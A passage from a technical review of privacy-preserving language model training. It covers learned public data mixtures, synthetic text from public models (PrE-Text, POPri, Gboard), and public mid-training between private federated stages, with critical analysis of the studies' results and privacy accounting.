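| OpenWebMath | 2 | – | 14.04 | – |
| OpenWebMath | 5 | – | 14.02 | – |

At ε = 1, DP-MixMin lowered perplexity by 16% on Enron and 13% on OpenWebMath compared with equal weights, even though it left less private data for fine-tuning. Random search, which picked the best of several random mixtures, did slightly worse than equal weights, even though it used at least as much computation as DP-MixMin and added no noise to the selection.

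On Enron, learning the weights from 20% of the data instead of 10% lowered average perplexity from 17.97 to 17.52 and made the results vary much less between runs. The standard deviation at 10% was 2.72, which is larger than the gain over equal weights, so the result at 10% is weak evidence by itself.

Raising the privacy budget from ε = 1 to ε = 5 lowered the equal-weights model's perplexity on OpenWebMath by only 0.03, while changing the mixture lowered it by 1.83. This suggests that performance depended mostly on the public mixture and that private fine-tuning added very little. The larger budget, which means less noise, helped on Enron, but DP-MixMin at ε = 1 still beat equal weights at ε = 5. The results don't include perplexities from before private fine-tuning, which would show directly how much that stage contributed.

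Memory limits may be one reason it contributed so little, because they led Chen and colleagues to fine-tune only the last two layers and the output layer, which restricts how much the model can change. Noise is another likely reason on Enron. Two layers of this model have about 25 million parameters, so with 100 people per step and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in each averaged gradient is about 50 times as long as the largest possible signal.

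The batch size may also make the Enron guarantee weaker than reported. After Chen and colleagues set aside data for testing and for learning the weights, only about 80 people seem to have remained for fine-tuning, fewer than the 100 in each batch. If so, some people must have counted more than once in the same step, which would weaken user-level privacy unless the privacy accounting allowed for it.

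It's also unclear how much a learned mixture would help in practice. Most developers would start from a model trained on far more than 7.1 billion public tokens, and the experiments don't compare DP-MixMin with such a model or with selective pretraining. The mixture might matter less for a model that has already seen a wide range of text. Model size is less of a concern, at least over a small range. Thudi and colleagues found that, without privacy, mixtures learned from 160-million-parameter proxies usually also improved 410-million-parameter models, though these are still tiny by current standards.

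## Using public language models to write synthetic training text

A developer can have a public language model write text that resembles the private text, instead of searching for similar public text. The simplest way is to describe the target text in a prompt and pretrain on the results. This involves no private data, so it uses none of the privacy budget. A more elaborate method uses private data to guide the generation. Users' devices report, with added noise, which synthetic texts are most like their own, and the server generates more of that kind. This uses privacy budget, but some researchers argue that the resulting text is good enough to replace private training on the devices altogether.

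### Google's synthetic chats for Gboard

Wu and colleagues used prompting to generate synthetic training text for Gboard's next-word model, which Google had previously pretrained on C4. They prompted PaLM 2-S, a Google language model that they count as public because its training data contains nothing typed on Gboard.

They first used PaLM 2 to filter C4 for passages on topics that people were likely to discuss on their phones. This left 136 GB of text, about 17% of the collection. The filter resembles the selection methods in the previous section, but it relies on common sense about phone users rather than on their data.

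PaLM 2 then wrote chats from scratch. Each prompt gave a person's age and gender, the chat app they were using, and the time. PaLM 2 listed people this person might message, then topics for each recipient, and finally wrote a conversation on each topic. This produced about 30 million conversations, but they were less varied than C4. They contained only 79.3% of the 30,000 words in Gboard's vocabulary, compared with 99.6% for C4, and a model can't learn anything about a word that never appears in its training data.

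Wu and colleagues also had PaLM 2 rewrite a fifth of the filtered web passages as chats to add variety. These 10 million conversations contained 99.0% of the vocabulary. The table shows how accurately the model predicted users' next words after pretraining on each collection but before any private training.

| Pretraining text | Size | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 782 GB | 11.82% | 4.41% |
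| Filtered C4 | 136 GB | 14.25% | 4.91% |
| Synthetic chats | 29 GB | 13.08% | 4.01% |
| Filtered C4 and synthetic chats | 166 GB | 14.52% | 5.25% |

The full mixture raised accuracy in the United States by 2.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 22.8%. Filtering alone accounts for 2.4 of those points, so most of the benefit came from using PaLM 2 to filter existing text rather than to write new text. In India, the chats alone did worse than C4, but they helped when combined with the filtered text.

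### What remained after federated training

Wu and colleagues then trained the models on users' phones with differential privacy. In the United States, the model pretrained on the mixture reached 17% accuracy after about 600 rounds, while the one pretrained on C4 took about 1,100. The gap mostly closed as training continued, and Xu and Zhang describe the mixture model's final accuracy as "slightly higher".

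A live test compared the two models after equally long private training with the same privacy guarantee (ε = 6.55 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ in the United States). With the synthetic text, the share of words American users had to change improved by 0.64%, and their typing speed by 0.11%. In India, the improvements were only 0.05% and 0.04%. The synthetic text therefore helped mainly by reducing the number of training rounds needed, which would let a developer stop private training earlier.

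Google now uses synthetic text to pretrain Gboard's small models, but Xu and Zhang say that private training on user data is "still critical" when launching them. They report that adapting small models to user data has improved key measures of mobile typing by 3% to 13%. These may not be the measures used in the live test, but the difference in scale suggests that better pretraining text couldn't have replaced private training.

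Synthetic text is also useful for models that are too large to train on phones. For Gboard's proofreading feature, Google uses its Gemini model to insert common grammar and typing errors into synthetic messages, creating pairs of faulty and correct sentences. Small models trained privately on users' phones then help identify the most realistic examples, which get more weight in training.

Wu and colleagues tried an early version of this idea on their 166 GB mixture. They mainly kept texts to which Gboard's model assigned at least as high a probability after private training as before. This filtering was post-processing of an already private model, so it used no additional privacy budget. Pretraining a new model on the remaining 32 GB raised accuracy in the United States from 14.52% to 15.09%, but accuracy in India fell slightly, from 5.25% to 5.18%.

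### How PrE-Text works

*How to DP-fy Your Data (2025)*, a guide to private synthetic data, divides the methods for text into three families. A developer can fine-tune the generator with differential privacy, add privacy protection while the generator is producing text, or use private evolution, which repeatedly selects and varies synthetic examples. Private evolution suits phones well because they can compare a large generator's output with their own text, even though they can't fine-tune the generator.

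Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *PrE-Text*, adapted private evolution to text on users' devices. Their method works as follows:

1. The server starts with a set of public passages, which came from C4 in their experiments.
2. It converts the passages into embeddings and sends these to the clients. Each client finds the nearest embedding to each of its private texts and gives it one vote.
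3. Each client adds noise to its vote counts, and secure aggregation shows the server only the totals. The server subtracts a fixed threshold from each total and sets negative results to zero, which removes many entries that are mostly noise.
4. The server draws a new set of passages at random, in proportion to the remaining votes. It then hides some words in each passage and has RoBERTa fill the gaps, which produces variations for the next vote.
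5. After 11 rounds, the server collects the winning passages from every round. It shows Llama 2 7B three of them at a time and asks for a similar text, until it has 2 million texts.
6. The server trains the final model on these texts.

Suppose three passages have noisy totals of 90, 40 and 12 votes and the threshold is 20. They keep 70, 20 and 0 votes, so on average the first makes up 78% of the next set, the second makes up 22%, and the third is dropped.

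Only the voting uses privacy budget. Its noise has to cover all the votes one client can cast, which gives user-level privacy. The server can reuse the synthetic text to train any number of models, including ones that don't fit on a phone. When Hou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 50,000 PrE-Text examples at ε = 1.29, its next-token accuracy on a private dataset of web pages about jobs rose from 45.8% to 52.2%, close to the 52.6% they reached without privacy.

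Apple has used a similar vote to improve text generation in its email features. Its servers generate messages on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, and send the messages' embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares these embeddings with a few recent emails and sends back a noisy signal about which is closest. If the tennis message gets many votes, Apple can add variations about other sports for the next vote. Apple says it uses this text for training and testing, but gives no accuracy results or privacy budget.

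### Training the generator on preferences

PrE-Text discards unpopular passages and never changes the generator. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* that both choices waste information. Their method, POPri, uses clients' feedback to fine-tune the generator.

In each round, the server has Llama 3 8B generate ten texts for each of 1,800 prompts. Each client scores all 18,000 texts by their average similarity to its private texts. It then clips its vector of scores to a norm of at most 1 and adds noise, and the server sees only each text's total score across clients. For each prompt, the server pairs the highest-scoring text with the fifth-highest and trains the model to favor the highest-scoring one.

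The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers commonly use to make chatbots produce the kinds of answers people prefer. For a prompt x, the loss is

−log s(τ · [log(p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x)) − log(p₀(y₁|x) / p₀(y₂|x))]).

Here p is the current generator, p₀ is the original public model, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and τ controls how far the generator may move from the original. At first the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the generator favors y₁ over y₂ more strongly than the original model does.

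POPri uses similarity scores because votes for the nearest text are too sparse. Often none of the ten texts for a prompt gets any votes, so the choice of y₁ and y₂ is essentially random. Using the fifth-ranked text as y₂ gives a final accuracy of 68.6%, compared with 66.4% for the worst-ranked text. The worst text may be so unlike the private data that the generator learns little from the comparison. If y₂ were the second-ranked text, noise could easily swap it with the top one.

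Too many rounds can make the synthetic text worse. In one 20-round run, the synthetic text most resembled the private text in round 7 and later became less varied. Hou and colleagues chose the best version of the generator by comparing its text with held-out data from the same source, but their privacy calculation doesn't include this step.

### Comparison with training on devices

Both studies trained DistilGPT-2 on synthetic text and compared it with copies trained directly on clients' data. The table shows next-token accuracy. The first four datasets are from the PrE-Text study, at ε = 1.29, and the last two are from the POPri study, at ε = 1. "On devices" means federated training with DP-FTRL, which did about as well as private federated averaging or better in every case.

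| Private data | No private data | On devices | PrE-Text | POPri | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 70.2% | 70.3% | 71.8% | – | 73.0% |
| Forums | 66.1% | 66.5% | 67.2% | – | 68.4% |
| Microblogs | 66.9% | 66.7% | 68.0% | – | 68.9% |
| Coding questions | 63.3% | 64.5% | 65.0% | – | 68.0% |
| Biology abstracts | 60.6% | 61.8% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| Parliamentary speeches | 68.4% | 69.1% | 70.4% | 71.3% | 74.5% |

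Synthetic text outperformed training on devices on all six datasets. On the biology abstracts, POPri closed about 69% of the gap between using no private data and training without privacy, while training on devices closed 10%. But the POPri study's "no private data" model had no further training, so some of POPri's gain may come from learning from a much larger model. The PrE-Text study accounts for this with a baseline that uses text Llama 2 generated from public examples.

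One reason to expect synthetic text to do well is that the noise can be much smaller relative to the signal. In the POPri study's experiment on biology abstracts, 72,000 clients took part in every round, and the noise multiplier was 19.3 at ε = 1. By the earlier formula, the noise in the averaged update to DistilGPT-2's 82 million parameters was about 2.4 times as long as the largest possible signal, compared with about 0.04 times for POPri's 18,000 scores.

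However, training on devices more likely did so badly because it lasted only 20 rounds, whereas Gboard's lasts more than a thousand. Noise doesn't explain the result, since raising ε from 1 to 7 reduced the noise almost sixfold, yet accuracy on the abstracts stayed at 61.8%. Similarly, in the PrE-Text study, which allowed 100 rounds but had only 1,250 clients, a looser privacy budget improved device training by at most 0.2 points. Longer or better-tuned training might have narrowed the gap considerably.

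Synthetic text also requires much less work from clients. The POPri study estimated this work per round and measured the times on a graphics processor (GPU).

| Method | Numbers downloaded per client | Numbers uploaded per client | Client time | Server time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on devices | 82 million | 82 million | 4.8 s | Negligible |
| Private evolution | 700,000 | 1,800 | 0.0027 s | 326 s |
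| POPri | 7 million | 18,000 | 0.01 s | 13,548 s |

The saving in client time would probably be smaller on a phone. On an ordinary processor, the PrE-Text study measured 3 seconds per text for training and up to 0.5 seconds for embedding and voting, so training took about six times as long. POPri also moves much of the work to the server, which needs almost four hours of GPU time per round.

How much communication this saves depends on the model. Both studies trained every weight of DistilGPT-2 on the devices, but an adapter would have been much smaller to send. Gboard's entire model has only about 6 million parameters. With a model that small, a phone would download slightly more for one round of POPri than for one round of ordinary federated training, though it would still upload far less.

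### Clients with unequal resources

Hospitals and companies have more text and computing power than phones, so some of them can fine-tune the generator themselves. *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Gounley and Hanson, 2026) combines private fine-tuning by well-equipped institutions with voting by the rest.

The well-equipped institutions first train a shared generator with DP-SGD. Every institution then reports noisy counts of how many of its records belong to each category, such as a medical subject, and the server generates text in those proportions. Finally, in a single round of voting, the less well-equipped institutions choose the synthetic texts closest to their own records in the same category, and the server resamples the text according to the noisy votes.

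A test of this voting method used medical abstracts from PubMed, divided evenly among 20 simulated institutions. A classifier trained on the synthetic text had to recognize abstracts about chemicals and drugs. Accuracy stayed at about 64.6% after voting on text from the original GPT-2 generator. When one institution had fine-tuned the generator at ε = 8, accuracy was 62.2% before voting and 80.3% after it. Voting seems to need a generator that already produces some good candidates. Part of the gain may also come from having more data, since the votes draw on the other 19 institutions' records.

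Voting helped less when the fine-tuning institutions had unrepresentative data. With two institutions that held only abstracts about people and healthcare, it raised accuracy on chemicals and drugs from 50.3% to 56.6%. With two that held a representative mix, it raised that accuracy from 63.3% to 81.0%. The privacy guarantee covers single records, while the guarantees in PrE-Text and POPri cover users. The method also assumes that the categories aren't private.

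*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a different design, for devices that can't take part in many rounds. It needs each device at most twice. Devices first help the server find regions of the embedding space that contain texts from many users. Those with texts in these regions then contribute to a noisy average embedding for each region, and a model turns the averages into text. On four benchmarks, the design performed comparably to the best method that collects all the text in one place. It also makes synthetic text unlikely to closely resemble an unusual private message, a resemblance that differential privacy alone doesn't prevent. The design requires two servers whose operators don't share what they see.

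### Testing on text the public model doesn't know

Private evolution can choose only among texts that the public model can write. Hou and colleagues give the example of clients whose messages are all in Spanish and a generator that writes only English. The clients would have to vote for English texts, however irrelevant. Direct private training doesn't depend on a generator in this way.

Test data that the public model has already seen can hide this weakness. Three of the four private datasets in the PrE-Text study were parts of C4, which was public before Llama 2 came out, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't rule out that Llama 2 had seen them. The POPri study is more convincing because its abstracts and speeches are newer than Llama 3 8B's training data. Even so, new biology abstracts mostly use familiar words and phrases, so a model can predict many of their tokens without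 learning any new biology.

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *SynBench*, measured the effect of overlap directly by exposing OLMo 2, an open language model, to increasing amounts of the supposedly private text. The synthetic data the model then produced improved a classifier's performance by up to 3.4%. They also tested private generation methods on nine medical, financial and legal datasets. Synthetic text was generally better where they estimated more overlap with the generator's pretraining data. On a dataset of sentences from cancer research, one classifier had an F1 of 71.7% when trained on real text. When trained on text from private evolution, it scored 11.0% without noise and 7.1% at ε = 4, while always guessing the most common label would score 9.1%. On other datasets, private evolution was often the best method under differential privacy, but no method was best on every dataset.

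A more capable generator doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) reports that private evolution failed on descriptions of hospital patients even without noise. On one test, a more powerful commercial model did worse than the smaller Qwen2.5 7B because its first texts were less like the private ones, and it never caught up. *MAPLE* (Chien, Hu and McKenna, 2026) therefore privately extracts a table of facts about the private texts and uses it to guide the first synthetic examples. This improved quality and reduced the number of calls to the public model.

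*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this dependence on the generator. General bounds on how well private synthetic data can match real data are almost useless for text embeddings, so any explanation of why private evolution works has to rely on properties of the public model.

The hardest test so far is whether synthetic text can teach a model facts it couldn't already have known. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) built one collection of text about invented creatures and another of news published after the model's training data ends. The answers to the main test questions appeared in about 200 or more separate records, so the privacy guarantee didn't rule out learning them. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 on each collection with DP-SGD, had it write synthetic text, and trained a fresh copy of Gemma 3 on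 that text. They used the same model for both steps so that the second copy couldn't benefit from text written by a stronger model.

| Training text for Gemma 3 4B | Creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real text | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic text, no privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic text, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic text, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Synthetic text can carry new facts, but most of them disappeared under differential privacy, even with a privacy budget as loose as ε = 100. Training on synthetic news written at ε = 10 made the model less accurate than no training. The text still resembled real text, though. On MAUVE, which measures that similarity from 0 to 1, the text about creatures fell only from 0.83 to 0.73.

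Private evolution did no better. With the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 at ε = 10, accuracy was 0.2% on the creatures and 9.2% on news, compared with 1.0% and 9.6% without training. A generator whose training data did not include an invented creature is very unlikely to write its name, so clients never get to vote for it.

When Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 directly on the real text with DP-SGD, it did only slightly better than with synthetic text and remained far below the non-private models. Most of the loss on new facts therefore came from private training itself.

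## Public mid-training between two stages of private federated learning

Selecting public text that resembles private text usually takes an extra tool, such as the classifier that Yu and colleagues trained to recognize Enron emails. In federated training, the model itself can do this job. After a few hundred rounds, a keyboard model has learned something about how its users write, so a server can use it to score public text without seeing anyone's messages. In a study released in 2023 and published at a computational linguistics conference in 2024, Wang and colleagues built a training schedule on this idea and named it public mid-training.

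The small model starts from random weights, with only its vocabulary taken from a public model. It trains first on users' devices, then briefly on selected public text at the server, and then on the devices again. The public stage therefore falls between two private ones, although the name "mid-training" might suggest a stage between public pretraining and private fine-tuning.

### The procedure

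Wang and colleagues tested the schedule in a simulation whose clients were 342,000 Stack Overflow users, who had written 135.8 million example sentences. The public text was the news-like part of C4. The small model was either an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text token by token and keeps a running summary, or a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Both had a single layer and were small enough for a phone. The large public model was LaMDA, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters.

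A full run has 1,600 private rounds with 100 clients in each:

1. The small model starts from random weights and trains for 800 rounds with DP-FTRL.
2. The server takes every text in the public collection and computes its average log-probability per token, once under the small model and once under LaMDA.
3. It adds the two numbers, ranks the texts by the total and keeps the top 0.08%.
4. It trains the small model on these texts without noise, using LaMDA as a teacher.
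5. The small model goes back to the clients for another 800 rounds of DP-FTRL.

Suppose the small model gives a web page about fixing a printer an average log-probability of −4 and LaMDA gives it −3, for a total of −7. A football report with scores of −6 and −3 totals −9, so the printer page ranks higher. The small model's score should be high for text that resembles users' posts. The researchers included LaMDA's score because they assumed that text to which a large public model assigns high probability tends to be well written and easy to learn from.

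They illustrated the assumption with 10,000 private texts and 10,000 public ones. For this check only, they overfitted a small model to the private posts without any noise. The private texts clustered where both this model and the public model had low perplexity, while the public texts were much more spread out. This is consistent with the assumption, but two texts with the same pair of perplexities can be about different things, so a public text that falls among the private ones may not resemble a forum post.

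The public stage is very short. With a teacher, it takes 8,000 steps with a batch size of 128, or about a million sequences of at most 20 tokens each.

### Why selection adds no privacy loss

Steps 2 to 4 use the private data only through the model that step 1 produced, so the scoring, the ranking and the public training are all post-processing. The list of selected texts therefore can't reveal more about a user than the model at round 800 could. This argument would fail if the server scored text with a model trained without noise, like the one in the illustration.

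The stated privacy budgets of ε = 1.77 and ε = 18.71 cover all 1,600 private rounds but not the choice to pause at round 800, which the researchers made by comparing accuracy on held-out private posts.

The privacy accounting was simple partly because the training was simulated. The 1,600 rounds of 100 clients needed only 160,000 of the 342,000 members, so no client had to take part in more than one round, and none did. Real phones return after a few days, so many would contribute to both private stages. Wu and colleagues considered mid-training for Gboard and noted that it would complicate the production system and need specialized privacy accounting.

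### Borrowing a tokenizer

A tokenizer divides text into tokens. The small model can learn from LaMDA's predictions only if both models divide text the same way, so Wang and colleagues gave it LaMDA's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces. Earlier research on private federated language models mostly used a list of common words instead, often taken from the users' own text.

LaMDA's tokenizer also seemed to improve accuracy. Without any public training, the LSTM predicted 20.5% of tokens correctly at ε = 1.77 with this tokenizer, compared with 18.7% when its vocabulary was the 10,000 most common words in the private text. At ε = 18.71, accuracy was 24.5% and 21.4%, respectively. A vocabulary of 32,000 words did worse than the 10,000-word one at both privacy budgets, perhaps because each additional word adds parameters and therefore noise.

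However, the comparison favors word pieces. To put the scores on one scale, the researchers split each word into LaMDA's pieces and counted all of them as correct if the word model had predicted the word, and none otherwise. So only a word-piece model can earn partial credit for a word.

It's also unclear whether the tokenizer helped because it was public or because it used word pieces. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) found that a tokenizer built from mismatched public text raised perplexity by 20% compared with an ideal one built directly from users' text. In the study's solution, as in mid-training, the server pauses private training partway through. It has the partly trained model generate text, builds a new tokenizer from that text, adjusts the model's embeddings to fit and then resumes. This is also post-processing, so it uses no extra privacy budget,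 and it came within 1% of the ideal tokenizer. The two sets of results don't conflict, because the study also found word pieces better suited to federated learning than whole words. A public word-piece tokenizer may well beat a private word list and still be worse than a word-piece tokenizer fitted to the users.

### Learning from LaMDA's predictions

Training a small model to imitate a larger one is called distillation. For each position in the public text, LaMDA supplies its probabilities for the ten tokens that it considers most likely. The loss for the small model is

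loss = −log p(actual token) − β · Σ q(v) log p(v),

where p is the small model's probability, q(v) is LaMDA's probability for token v, and the sum runs over LaMDA's ten tokens. The first part is the ordinary language modeling loss, and β sets how much the teacher counts.

For the last word of "The train leaves at noon", LaMDA might give probabilities of 0.5 to "noon", 0.3 to "midnight" and 0.2 to "six", while the small model gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The ordinary loss is then −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61 and the teacher's part is about 1.75, so with β = 0.1 the total is about 1.78. The ordinary loss falls only when the small model gives "noon" a higher probability, but the teacher's part also falls when it gives "midnight" or "six" a higher probability. Without the teacher, the small model would need many more sentences to learn that these words are reasonable continuations.

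The researchers chose β from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so the teacher contributed a fairly small correction to the usual loss. Using the teacher's ten most likely tokens worked better than using five, three or one. The server can save LaMDA's probabilities once and reuse them for any small model with the same tokenizer.

None of this needs noise, because the small model learns from LaMDA using only public text. Learning from a teacher on private data is harder. *DP-OPD* (2026) proposes having a small model generate text while the teacher supplies target probabilities for each token, and using DP-SGD to protect the small model's updates.

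### Why average two scores

Adding two log-probabilities ranks texts in the same order as averaging them, and Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the average. The server would ideally like to know ℓ(x), the true log-probability of text x among the private data. It has two imperfect estimates. LaMDA's is wrong because web text differs from users' text, and the small model's is wrong because of noise and limited data. Let d² be the squared error of LaMDA's estimate over all texts and σ² the expected squared error of the small model's. The theorem gives

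error of the average = (d² + σ²)/4.

This follows from expanding the square of the average's error, which is half of LaMDA's error plus half of the small model's. The expansion has three terms: a quarter of d², a quarter of σ² and a term for how far the two errors point in the same direction. The last term disappears if the small model's errors average out to zero, which the theorem assumes.

If d² and σ² are both 4, the average has an error of 2, half that of either estimate. If d² = 1 and σ² = 9, the average has an error of 2.5, much lower than the small model's 9 but higher than LaMDA's 1, so including the private score increases the error. The average beats both estimates only if neither error is more than three times the other.

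A weighted average would avoid this problem. With weight w on LaMDA's estimate, the error is w²d² + (1 − w)²σ², which is smallest at w = σ²/(d² + σ²). In the second example, the best weight is 0.9 and the error is 0.9, slightly lower than with LaMDA alone. But the developer doesn't know d² or σ², and the study leaves the choice of weights to future work.

The assumption that the small model's errors average out can't be exactly true. On private text, no model can assign a higher log-probability on average than the true distribution does, and only a perfect model can equal it. The small model and LaMDA are both imperfect, so their scores are too low on average. If their errors were always in the same direction, the average in the first example would have an error of 4, and combining the scores would gain nothing.

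The theorem also covers only how well the server can estimate ℓ, not whether the highest-scoring texts are the best ones to train on. Even with perfect estimates, the top 0.08% would be the most predictable text and would leave out the unusual questions that make up much of a programming forum. The researchers' term for the selection step, "distribution matching", is therefore somewhat too strong.

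They did test whether LaMDA's score helps by ranking texts with the small model alone. The table shows next-token accuracy after the full run.

| Score used for selection | LSTM, ε = 1.77 | LSTM, ε = 18.71 | Transformer, ε = 1.77 | Transformer, ε = 18.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model and LaMDA | 28.01% | 30.63% | 27.17% | 29.83% |
| Small model only | 27.77% | 30.56% | 26.70% | 30.18% |

Adding LaMDA's score helped at the strict budget, by 0.24 and 0.47 points. At the loose budget, it made almost no difference to the LSTM and made the transformer 0.35 points worse. This is roughly what the theorem predicts, since LaMDA's score should help less when the small model's own estimate contains less noise.

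### Results

The LSTM did poorly with public or private training alone. On held-out posts, it reached 16.9% after public pretraining on the whole corpus and 20.5% after 1,600 private rounds at ε = 1.77. It reached 27.3% with public pretraining followed by private training. The main comparison uses a separate test set of 16.5 million examples and averages three runs of each setup.

| Public training | Share of public corpus | LSTM, ε = 1.77 | LSTM, ε = 18.71 | Transformer, ε = 1.77 | Transformer, ε = 18.71 |
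|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.68% | 28.87% | 23.98% | 28.29% |
| Before private training | 100% | 28.01% | 30.70% | 28.05% | 30.10% |
| Before, with distillation | 1% | 28.68% | 31.13% | 27.75% | 30.19% |
| Before, with distillation | 0.08% | 26.18% | 29.53% | 25.31% | 29.36% |
| Middle, random text | 0.08% | 26.67% | 29.76% | 25.83% | 29.15% |
| Middle, random text, with distillation | 0.08% | 27.01% | 30.18% | 26.04% | 29.47% |
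| Middle, selected text, with distillation | 0.08% | 28.01% | 30.63% | 27.17% | 29.83% |

With 0.08% of the corpus, mid-training on selected text beat pretraining in all four columns. For the LSTM, it matched pretraining on the whole corpus at ε = 1.77 and came within 0.1 points of it at ε = 18.71. For the transformer, it fell short of pretraining on the whole corpus by 0.9 and 0.3 points at the same two values of ε.

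But pretraining on 1% of the corpus with distillation was 0.4 to 0.7 points better than mid-training in every column. It takes about a day on one graphics processor and doesn't require interrupting the private run. It was also about as good as pretraining on the whole corpus, though the study's claim that it improved accuracy for both kinds of model is slightly too strong, because the transformer lost 0.3 points at ε = 1.77.

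Mid-training saves only training time, taking a few hours instead of more than a week for the whole corpus, according to the study. A shortage of public text can't be the reason to prefer mid-training, because selecting the top 0.08% requires a corpus 1,250 times larger than the selection.

That saving doesn't include the computation needed to score the corpus. By the usual estimate, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and scoring takes two. Pretraining a model with 10 million parameters therefore takes about 60 million operations per token, while scoring with LaMDA takes 4 billion. Scoring the whole corpus with LaMDA takes more than 60 times as much computation as the pretraining that mid-training was meant to avoid. LaMDA's scores don't depend on the private data, so a company could compute them once and reuse them for many small models. The company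 could also score text with the small model alone, which kept about three quarters of the gain from selection for the LSTM at ε = 1.77.

### Separating timing from selection

The mid-training schedule changes both when the public stage happens and which text it uses. Comparing the two distilled runs on random text, one with the public stage at the start and one with it in the middle, isolates the effect of timing. The 26.67% run had no teacher, so comparing it with the 26.18% run does not isolate timing. The next table starts from no public training and shows how many points each change added.

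| Change | LSTM, ε = 1.77 | LSTM, ε = 18.71 | Transformer, ε = 1.77 | Transformer, ε = 18.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a short distilled stage at the start | +5.50 | +0.66 | +1.33 | +1.07 |
| Move it to the middle | +0.83 | +0.65 | +0.73 | +0.11 |
| Select the text | +1.00 | +0.45 | +1.13 | +0.36 |

For the LSTM at the strict budget, a million random sequences at the start provided three quarters of the total gain. Timing and selection each added about a point or less. For the transformer at the loose budget, the effect of timing was no larger than the variation between runs.

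The experiments use selected public text only between the two private stages, so they don't show whether it would have worked as well at the start. A developer could test this by selecting text with a separate private classifier, as Yu and colleagues did, and then pretraining on it.

### When to pause

Wang and colleagues also moved the public stage to different points in the LSTM's private training. The accuracies from these experiments are for the held-out posts, so they are slightly lower than the test results above.

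| Private rounds before the public stage | Random, ε = 1.77 | Selected, ε = 1.77 | Random, ε = 18.71 | Selected, ε = 18.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.41% | – | 28.38% | – |
| 400 | 26.43% | 27.08% | 29.55% | 30.07% |
| 800 | 26.73% | 27.73% | 29.70% | 30.37% |
| 1,200 | 25.20% | 26.40% | 28.93% | 29.45% |
| 1,600 | – | 18.40% | – | 19.34% |

Ending training on public text was by far the worst choice. The model did worse than with no public training, and the privacy budget hardly affected the result. Eight thousand steps on news-like text seem to have overwritten most of what the model had learned from the forum, leaving it only a little better than a model trained on no private posts.

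The researchers explain the peak at round 800 mainly by selection. They argue that a model trained for only 400 rounds is poor at identifying text that resembles the private data, and that a model trained on public text late stays biased toward it. The first part of this explanation is incomplete, because accuracy rose and fell in the same way in the columns for random text, where no model selected the text. At ε = 1.77, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with the public stage at round 800 than at round 0. Timing accounts for 1.3 of those points and selection for 1.0.

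The small model's selections do seem to improve with more private training, at least at the strict budget. The gain from selection there was 0.65 points after 400 rounds, 1.00 after 800 and 1.20 after 1,200. The later pause probably did worse overall because only 400 private rounds remained to reverse the shift toward news text.

It isn't clear why random public text should help more in the middle of private training than at the start. The noise-free steps might repair some of the damage from the first 800 noisy rounds, or the later position might simply leave fewer noisy rounds to degrade what the model learned from the public text. In Ganesh and colleagues' photograph experiment, public data worked better at the start of private training than at the end, but they didn't test the middle, so the result doesn't settle the question.

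### A baseline that doesn't match

The study reports two accuracies for the LSTM trained at ε = 18.71 without public data, 24.45% in one table and 28.87% in the main results. The first is for the held-out set of 10,000 posts and the second is for the test set, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 4.4 points. Nine other setups seem to have results for both sets, and their test accuracy is only 0.2 to 1.2 points higher.

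The paper doesn't explain the gap. The experiments included a search over server and client learning rates, which may have found better settings before the final runs. The higher figure also looks more plausible next to the transformer's 28.29%.

The measured benefit of public data depends considerably on the baseline. Full pretraining adds 5.7 points at ε = 18.71 in the earlier table and 1.8 in the main results. The tokenizer comparison uses the lower figure, so its results at this budget may reflect tuning as much as tokenizers. If tuning can move accuracy by more than four points, differences of less than a point between training schedules are meaningful only if the researchers tuned every schedule equally well.

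### How realistic the test was

Noise was much stronger in this simulation than it is on real phones. At ε = 1.77, the noise multiplier was 8.83 for 100 clients per round, while Gboard's larger setting used 7 for 6,500 phones. Relative to the number of clients, the simulated noise was about 80 times as large. At ε = 18.71, it was about 10 times as large. Public data helped much less at this looser privacy budget, so it could help even less in a system the size of Gboard.

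The public models' training data may also have included some of the Stack Overflow posts used as private data. The researchers compared web addresses and post numbers to check that the news-like part of C4 didn't overlap with Stack Overflow, but this would miss posts copied to other sites. They describe no similar check for LaMDA's training data. If LaMDA was trained on Stack Overflow posts, distillation could have passed some of what it learned to the small model, and its scores would have favored similar text. A company whose users write private messages can't expect the same help, because a public model wouldn't have been trained on those messages.

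The most important missing experiment is mid-training a model that has already been pretrained well on public data. Public pretraining uses none of the privacy budget, so almost any developer would do it first. After 800 private rounds, a pretrained model would probably be better at evaluating public text, but it would also have less left to learn from that text. The results for models that start from random weights don't show which effect is larger.

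### Later work on the scoring idea

No one seems to have published a replication of the full schedule of private, public, then private training. Google's researchers have kept the idea of scoring text with a privately trained model but dropped the second private stage. Wu and colleagues filtered their synthetic mixture this way but didn't then train the resulting model on phones, so it is unknown whether its small gain in the United States would have lasted.

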